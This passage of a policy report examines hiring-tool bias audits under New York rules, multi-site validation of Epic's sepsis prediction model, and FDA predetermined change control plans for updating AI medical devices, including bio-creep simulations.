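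Women's shortlisting rates were slightly higher than men's for the lowest-paid jobs and for part-time jobs, so an average over all vacancies made the gaps in other jobs look smaller.

The study cannot establish what caused the disparities. The data contained no information on candidates' skills or experience, and 24 per cent of records lacked a gender entry. TalentClue's matching method was secret, and the agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts chose. The absence of people over 55 may be an artefact of how the dataset was cut or cleaned.

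New York's rules require auditors to measure outcomes at the step where the tool screens people. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory, but that is true of an audit that looks only at final hires. In 2017, analysts shortlisted roughly 18 per cent of candidates, and the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points. Those figures imply that the lower rate was around 0.7 times the higher one, which a yearly audit of shortlisting would have shown. By 2022, the gap was about 1.3 points on an overall rate of roughly 9 per cent, and the ratio was nearer 0.87.

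A New York audit would still have missed the differences by salary, working hours and age, because the rules do not require auditors to measure them. It is also unclear whether the law would apply to such a system, since an analyst reviewed the profiles by hand.

### The case for a yearly figure, and against it

The change in Barcelona is a good argument for auditing on a fixed schedule. The ratio changed considerably in five years, although the agency had no record of any retraining or deliberate intervention. Facchini, who found that audits of language models can go out of date within a year, recommends new audits whenever a model changes. That rule alone would not have required any new audits in Barcelona. A yearly audit can detect changes in the applicants, the staff and the vacancies as well as in the software, and anyone can check its date on a web page.

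The ratio is also cheap to calculate, and the auditor doesn't need to see the model or its code. When calculated from historical data, it describes real applicants, unlike the test that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. Because the city prescribes the formula, a vendor cannot choose the fairness measure that best suits its product. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account publicly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. Before the law, applicants had little chance of seeing such a figure.

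However, the figures are less comparable than they look. Two auditors can apply the same formula to different periods, jobs and groups of employers, and one may use test data where the other uses real records. A ratio of 0.95 from one company's applicants supports different conclusions from the same ratio for a pool of 50 companies, but readers may miss the difference unless they study the notes on data.

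Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, adds the objection that a group ratio cannot identify which applicants lost out or why. Barach proposes scoring each person again after replacing sex, race and closely related inputs with those of the favoured group, and flagging every decision that changes. In a test on US census income data, a reviewer who read the 5 per cent of decisions that the method ranked highest would find 55 per cent of the people those inputs had harmed, compared with 6 per cent if the reviewer chose cases by group. The comparison favours the method because Barach defines harm by the same substitution that the method uses to detect it. The method also misses any unlisted proxy and needs access to the running model, which many employers could not give an auditor.

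If an audit were required after every retraining instead of every year, the auditor would have to run each new model on test data or on past applicants, because the model would have no historical data. For a vendor with hundreds of models, this would be much more work than calculating one set of ratios a year.

The city could more easily fix the worst effect of pooling. An employer that already uses a tool must give the auditor its own records before it can rely on a pooled audit, so the auditor could publish that employer's ratios beside the pooled ones, with a warning where the numbers are small. If the summary also had to state which model versions produced the data and when the vendor last trained the current version, applicants and inspectors could see whether the audit covered the model now in use.

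## The Epic sepsis model, tuned separately to each hospital

Unlike most employers, hospitals usually learn later whether a prediction was right, so researchers can measure a model's accuracy at each hospital, even when every hospital runs a different version. The best-studied example is the Epic sepsis model, which estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Its maker, Epic Systems, has about 41 per cent of the US inpatient market for electronic health records, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

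The model uses data already in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, blood tests, vital signs and medicines. Every 15 minutes it gives the patient a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a cut-off chosen by the hospital, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

### Version 1: the same weights everywhere

Version 1, released in 2018, was a form of logistic regression. It multiplied each item of data by a fixed coefficient and combined the results into a score. Epic trained its models on data from a few hospitals and then offered them to the rest. A customer could use version 1 without training anything, and researchers at different hospitals were all testing the same model.

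Their results still varied. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and 922,754 encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits). The pooled AUROC was 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Across nine hospitals in one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The weights were identical, so the differences must have come from the patients, their records or their care.

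Results could differ even within one institution. Two University of Michigan studies used the same cut-off and found almost the same AUROC (0.63 and 0.62), but the positive predictive value was 12 per cent in one and 8 per cent in the other.

Version 1's alerts also tended to come late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Within the six-hour window that Epic recommended, the model detected 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

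One likely reason is that version 1 counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so the model's scores partly reflected the doctor's judgement. In one of the Michigan studies, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers included only scores from before treatment.

### Version 2: training on each hospital's own patients

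Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can run a general version or tune the model to their own patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) describes how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic had developed the model on data from three other health systems and fixed its structure, list of inputs and training settings. Local staff matched each input to the corresponding entry in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for training.

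By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. If every organisation using version 2 had tuned the model, there would have been about 95 different instances.

### The 2026 validation at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 adult encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six hospitals affiliated with Emory in Atlanta, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland that treats many poorer patients. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. After version 2 went live and began triggering the alerts, version 1 kept scoring the same patients in the background, so the two versions could be compared directly.

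The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a standard scale of organ failure between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the infection was suspected. They counted an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met this definition, left or died before the model scored them. On Epic's advice, they also ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine blood test. This excluded anyone who became septic in that hour without a result. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 (3.3 per cent) of the remaining encounters.

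To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that caught 60 per cent of the remaining sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
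| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every cut-off. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7 and 14 per cent. The improvement may come partly from the new method and partly from local tuning, but the study cannot separate their effects because all four systems had tuned version 2.

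The first-hour rule makes 60 per cent sensitivity look better than it is. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model flagged only about 42 per cent of Michigan's sepsis patients in time (60 per cent of the 70 per cent who remained) and about 54 per cent of Emory's.

### Why the same score meant different things

The score needed for 60 per cent sensitivity depends only on the patients who developed sepsis. At Emory, 60 per cent of those patients reached a score of 37 before sepsis began, but at Michigan the cut-off had to be 14 to catch the same share.

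Tuning is one possible reason. The score is not a probability, so two models trained on different patients can give different scores to people who are equally ill. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis.

The patients also differed. At Emory, 72 per cent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 per cent at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than infections that develop in hospital, which often affect patients who already have other serious illnesses. Septic patients at Michigan may have scored lower because their sepsis was harder to recognise.

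A hospital that copies a cut-off from elsewhere can therefore get a very different result. Epic suggests a cut-off score of 25 for an initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). By the figures above, that cut-off would catch at least 60 per cent of the cases studied at OHSU, Emory and MetroHealth, but a smaller share at Michigan.

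### Alerts per 1,000 encounters

The published figures also let readers estimate how many of every 1,000 encounters would trigger at least one alert at the 60 per cent cut-off.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| With sepsis and flagged (60%) | 25 | 11 |
| Without sepsis | 959 | 982 |
| Without sepsis but flagged (17% and 4%) | 163 | 39 |
| All flagged | 188 | 50 |

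Staff at Michigan would have nearly four times as many flagged patients to assess as staff at MetroHealth. Most of the difference comes from the model's lower specificity at Michigan, not from how common sepsis was. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan would have had about 63 flagged encounters per 1,000 instead of 188.

The same calculation for all four systems, weighted by their size, gives an average of about 93 per 1,000. A hospital that planned its staffing around that figure could get twice as many alerts as it expected, or about half as many.

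These figures count each encounter once, but the model scores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately, they found that staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

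### Results for different groups of patients

Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Differences in accuracy between groups closely matched differences in how common sepsis was, with no major exceptions. Dutta and colleagues found something similar at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients, who had the highest sepsis rate of the three.

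Age made a larger difference at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston where Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model. At a cut-off of 25, it caught 67 per cent of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35 per cent in those under 34. It also flagged 32 per cent of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the younger ones. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity for them is uncertain, but an overall figure would not have shown the gap between age groups.

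Small numbers limit the evidence on race as well. MetroHealth had more than 100,000 encounters, but only 30 of its sepsis cases were in Asian patients. The definition of sepsis could also hide racial differences in the model's performance, because a patient counts as septic only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the evaluation would not show whether the model missed those cases too.

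### What the comparison cannot separate

Each tuned model in the four-system study ran only on its own system's patients, so the differences between sites combine the effects of at least four things: the tuned models, the patients, staff's record-keeping, and the care they give. For example, a hospital that draws blood sooner gives the model better data in the first hour, and one that orders cultures more readily will record more sepsis. The study periods also ranged from two months at Emory to almost 18 months at OHSU.

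Researchers could separate some of these causes by running Michigan's model, MetroHealth's model and the general version on patients from both hospitals. Nobody has published such a test. Tuning may matter less than one would expect, since the general version had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, well within the range of the four tuned models. This is weak evidence, because Tufts had different patients and its researchers calculated the AUROC differently.

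The choice of sepsis definition matters even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues ran their tuned model on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing its scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three commonly used definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
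| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

An auditor could thus correctly report either 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model instance. The timing of the scores also matters. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC held up when the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

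The unit of analysis made the largest difference. The AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts uses each patient's highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues tested hourly whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms that septic patients set off long before they fell ill.

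### Should hospitals validate the model repeatedly?

In a one-off external validation, researchers test a model on data from outside the place where it was developed. In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing this with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and again at intervals afterwards.

The Epic studies support the local part of this proposal. Michigan would have learned little about its own model from a favourable result at MetroHealth, and Wong and colleagues advise every health system to validate version 2 for itself. Patel and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Epic's tools in general. In their review of 22 studies, the model that predicts unplanned readmission had a pooled AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic reported, and the model that predicts death within a longer period had 0.76, compared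 with Epic's 0.89. They recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, then budget for a full local study and continued monitoring.

There is less evidence for repeating the test. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy week by week and found no decline, but they followed the model for less than six months. Repeating the test makes most sense after a known change, such as a new version, another round of tuning or a new laboratory routine. A scheduled check is also useful for catching changes that nobody noticed.

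Validating the model locally costs money because a hospital needs analysts who can extract the scores, apply a definition of sepsis and interpret the results. Many health systems already adopt such tools without any validation of their own. But much of the work is reusable, since the scores are already in the hospital's records and the code that identifies sepsis can run again the next year. The four systems in the 2026 study used a common method and combined their results without sharing patient data. Epic or a regulator could supply hospitals with a similar package, although somebody at each site would still have to check that it read the local records correctly.

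The model is harder to check at small hospitals because they see few sepsis cases. Two of the Mass General Brigham hospitals are critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural ones. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. If a model caught 60 per cent of those cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. Such a hospital can combine several years of data or join with similar hospitals, and statistical methods exist for testing many deployments together. It can also count its alerts every week, which requires no diagnoses and would quickly reveal a sudden change. Small hospitals also need longer to collect enough data for tuning. At the rate those two hospitals saw patients, one of them would need about three years to collect the 35,000 encounters Epic recommends.

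The third objection is that using a model changes the data researchers later judge it by. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with mild organ trouble. The patient may now meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. If early treatment instead prevents organ failure, a useful alert may count as a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues reply that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after version 2 went live, and that the routine did not change when the new alerts replaced the old ones. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the two errors could also partly cancel out. A hospital can avoid the problem by running a silent trial before it switches a model on, but once it relies on the alerts, it cannot easily turn them off for a later test. Doctors could instead review a sample of records by hand, which is slow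 but depends less on which tests and drugs the alert prompted.

Local validation is a better guide for the hospital that does it, but it should not replace outside studies entirely. A hospital that has paid to install a model has some incentive to conclude that it works, and it cannot tell from its own figures whether the same model does much better elsewhere. Independent researchers at several hospitals exposed the weaknesses of version 1.

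### What US rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria, one of which is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, gives the example of a program that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and sends an alert. This program is not exempt from regulation as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The example names no product, but it closely describes what Epic's model does. The guidance sets out the agency's view and is not legally binding.

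The FDA said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device, MedTech Dive reported, yet hospitals continued to use sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed. Many companies supplied these tools as general decision support, according to MedCity News (2026). Some of Epic's competitors have gone through review. The FDA cleared a sepsis monitoring system from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026, and its entry in the 510k Database shows no predetermined change control plan for later changes such as local adaptation.

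Separate rules cover what vendors must tell hospitals, under a federal certification programme for health-record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. They include its intended use, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the dates of any revisions. These dates could alert a hospital to a new version.

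ONC has withdrawn this requirement, along with a duty on developers to manage the risks of such tools. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency justified the proposal by citing a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the final rule still abolishes these "model cards", although it removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

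Epic already gives its customers documents about how it developed version 2, and hospitals can demand such information in their contracts. But even with a complete model card from Epic, Michigan could not have known how its tuned model would perform, because Epic's own test results did not show this. A disclosure rule suited to tuned models would also cover when the hospital last trained its local version, which cut-off that version uses, and how many cases it caught and false alarms it raised there.

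## Medical device changes approved in advance in the United States

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA approves some future changes to a medical device together with the first version. The maker can later retrain the model and release the new version without further review, as long as the change is in the plan and passes the tests the plan sets.

### Freezing a device or filing again

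The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker of a moderate-risk device shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three.

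The maker of a 510(k) device must file again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily have that effect, so makers had to choose between freezing the model (known in the industry as "locking" it) and filing again for each significant update.

A locked model is easy to regulate because every hospital runs the version that FDA examined. But patients, scanners and medical practice keep changing, and the maker cannot update the model with what it learns from them. Filing again for each update keeps FDA informed, but the update then has to wait for a review. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* quotes FDA's 2021 acknowledgment that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". Regulators face a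 dilemma that ethicists call "the update problem". According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, a regulator that approves an evolving system may expose patients to risks that develop later, while one that insists on locked systems gives up much of the benefit of machine learning.

### The law and the guidance

FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not have to file again for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan, as long as the device keeps its intended use. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended.

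Section 515C also limits how unreviewed updates affect other products. If another manufacturer seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan, it must use the version that FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. It can use an updated version only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

FDA set out what a plan should contain in its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued a new edition in August 2025, which includes a flowchart and example scenarios, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The new edition keeps the same three parts for a plan, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, which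 warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

The guidance is not legally binding. FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional and that a maker can still file for each change. The 2024 text explains the three parts in detail.

### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a model on more scans of the same type, accept images from another brand of scanner, add the patient's age as an input, or improve results for a group of patients that the original data covered poorly. A new medical purpose does not qualify. Most changes to the patients or conditions for which a device is indicated do not qualify either, because FDA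 finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective.

The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will produce, test and release each change. It covers four subjects.

1. Data management: the maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the intended patients, and how experts will decide the correct answer for each case. It must keep the test data away from the people and software that develop the model.
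2. Retraining: the maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a detected drift.
3. Performance evaluation: the maker fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks beforehand. It compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
4. Update procedures: the maker explains how it will install the update, revise the labelling, inform users and monitor the device afterwards. FDA also asks whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version.

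If a change fails its performance evaluation, the maker should record the failure and leave the change out. However, the maker may test again if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible when, for example, a file was corrupted, but it gives the maker some discretion over which failures count.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The maker compares the device with each individual change to the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, a new scanner might produce slightly darker images, and a new preprocessing step might darken them further.

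A maker that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission before it can release the change. If it releases the change without a required submission, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Global and local changes

The plan must state whether each change is global (the same for every copy of the device on the market) or local (different between copies, for example to suit a hospital or an individual patient). The maker should explain which local conditions justify a local change.

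The plan must also distinguish manual updates, which involve a person, from automatic ones, which software carries out alone. The two distinctions are independent, since engineers could manually prepare a separate model for each hospital, or software could automatically send one new model to all of them. FDA accepts proposals for automatic updates but considers them more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change the model.

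In one of FDA's examples, the plan for a program that recommends ventilator settings allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition at different sites. The maker collects new data, tests the model against patients' outcomes and adverse events as the protocol requires, and installs it only at the sites concerned. The maker does not need to file a new submission. In a second version of the example, the maker makes the same change but must file a new submission, because it has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in the protocol.

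This example shows that FDA considers a plan for site-specific retraining possible, which matters for products like the Epic sepsis model that hospitals tune to their own patients. All of FDA's examples are hypothetical, however, so this one does not show that the agency has authorised such a plan.

A local plan would need much more testing than a global one. Suppose a manufacturer prepares versions for 100 hospitals and uses a test that has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unacceptable version. If 40 of the versions are unacceptable, about two of those 40 will pass. The manufacturer also needs enough test cases from each hospital, which a small hospital may take years to supply.

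### One device, from permitted change to new submission

FDA's patient-monitoring example shows the limits of a plan for changes approved in advance. A program in an intensive care unit reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower false alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

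FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original model detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The maker retrains it on new data. False alarms fall significantly, and the statistical test rules out a sensitivity below 88 per cent. The maker can then update the labelling, tell users and release the new version, keeping a record of the change in its own files.

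Later the maker retrains the model again. Sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged, but staff notice that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker must file a new submission, because the plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it. A doctor might respond quite differently to a prediction of instability than to an alarm that it has begun, and nobody has assessed the risks.

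### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update, which added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, the program uses version 1.

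The researchers, who include IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 found three more of the 83 patients with the disease than version 1 did, and correctly cleared three more of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The plan allowed version 2 to be up to ten percentage points worse than version 1 in sensitivity and specificity, and the test ruled out a decline of that size in both. Version 2 also had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent.

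A ten-point margin is wide for a program that finds 41 per cent of cases, because after a drop of that size the program would miss almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 identified. The fixed targets are therefore an important safeguard, since they stay the same when the maker releases a new version.

The company had also validated version 1 on these 300 patients. Reusing them makes the comparison fair, because both versions are tested on the same cases. But the more often a company tests on the same patients, the more likely its model is to perform better on them than on other patients. FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept the 300 patients out of the training data, and acknowledge that their study is not a new external validation.

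### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2026). Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4 per cent) had an authorised plan. FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023.

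They also checked what the public could learn about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

| Reported publicly | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Of the plans for notifying users, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 30 per cent included direct correspondence. A hospital that does not reread the instructions could therefore miss an update.

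Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that some barrier remains unidentified. One likely reason for the low use is that the final guidance appeared only in the last 13 months of the three years they studied. MiRa Jacobs, an FDA official, said that plans were still at an early stage, Citeline reported in *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*.

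The process may discourage some makers, because they have to design the tests for future versions while still trying to get the first one authorised. If FDA finds faults in a plan that the company cannot resolve, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. The 43 devices would not include these cases. We also cannot tell from this figure how many makers with a plan have released an update under it.

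Device makers may have more reason to use predetermined change control plans in future. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the FDA recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which mark suspicious areas on scans, from 510(k) review, and reaffirmed that it prefers these plans as the way to manage later changes.

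### Bio-creep

Even if a maker follows its plan exactly, small permitted declines in performance can add up to a large one. For example, if the plan allows each update to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, a device that starts at 90 per cent sensitivity can fall to 80 per cent after ten updates that each passed.

A "non-inferiority" drug trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, the standard can gradually decline, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the danger is greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily.

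They studied a stricter rule than the one above: an update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than its margin and at least one measure improves. Let *m*ₖ(*f*) be the value of measure *k* for the current model *f*, and let *ε*ₖ be that measure's margin. A new model *f*′ is acceptable if *m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every measure, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

This rule does not prevent bio-creep either. Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, and a margin of five points:

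| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| First update | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| Second update | 78.75% | 78.75% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version because one measure rises and the other falls by less than five points, but the second update is worse than the original on both measures.

#### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each simulation 50 times with a margin of five points. In one scenario, the maker proposed models that declined in the pattern above over 200 rounds. In another, lasting 100 rounds, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

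| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit accumulated errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing new models with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first scenario, where the device lost about seven points. Comparing them with the original prevented this but did poorly in the second scenario, because once the models had become much better than the original, even a large drop in performance looked acceptable by comparison.

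The last policy in the table did well in both scenarios. It approves an update only if the update is acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits how often bad models are approved by chance. Any statistical test occasionally passes a bad model, so a company that submits enough of them will eventually get one approved. Feng and colleagues therefore capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in a moving window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the allowance is spread evenly over 15 tests, each test can have about a 1.3 per cent chance of passing a bad model, instead of the usual 5 per cent.

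A variant of the policy increases the budget whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone does not increase it, because a company could win repeated approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

Stricter tests delay good updates as well as bad ones. In a simulation where every proposed model was four points better than the one in use, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent under the policy with the error budget, 77.1 per cent under comparison with the last version, and 79.0 per cent when everything was approved. A real regulator does not know beforehand whether a company's updates will be good or bad.

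The simulations also mostly assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that the better of two models in one period was the worse in another, the policy with the error budget averaged 68.7 per cent, against 71.2 per cent for never updating. They suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

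#### How far FDA's comparisons help

FDA's guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last version. Together, these comparisons prevent a series of small declines from taking performance far below the original. They do not necessarily protect later improvements. Suppose updates raise a device's sensitivity from 80 to 90 per cent, and its change control plan tolerates a loss of one point per update. Ten more updates, each losing one point, could return the device to 80 per cent without failing either comparison.

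Makers would close this gap if they also compared each update with the best earlier version. FDA comes close to asking for this in an appendix to the guidance, where it asks how the maker will compare the device with "previously validated versions, including the original version". FDA could make comparison with the best earlier version an explicit condition when it authorises a plan.

### The case for advance approval, and two objections

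The main argument for plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that separate reviews could create bottlenecks and delay useful improvements. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such improvements could previously take years to reach a clinical product. The benefit to patients depends on the update, and in Fibresolve's case it was small.

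Advance approval also prevents the maker from choosing whichever measure makes a new model look best, because the maker and FDA agree on the pass mark before anyone knows how the model will perform. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the US plan the most developed external reference point for the EU's exemption for changes determined in advance.

One objection is that makers cannot foresee which changes will be useful. For example, nobody had planned the patient monitor's most valuable new ability. To get around this, a company could list every change it can imagine, and Feng and colleagues point out that it has an incentive to do so. But FDA wants a short list of specific changes, and a vague plan would be hard to test. Plans therefore suit predictable work, such as retraining on more data or supporting a new scanner. For other changes, the maker can file a new submission or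 ask FDA to amend the plan, which leaves it no worse off than if it had no plan.

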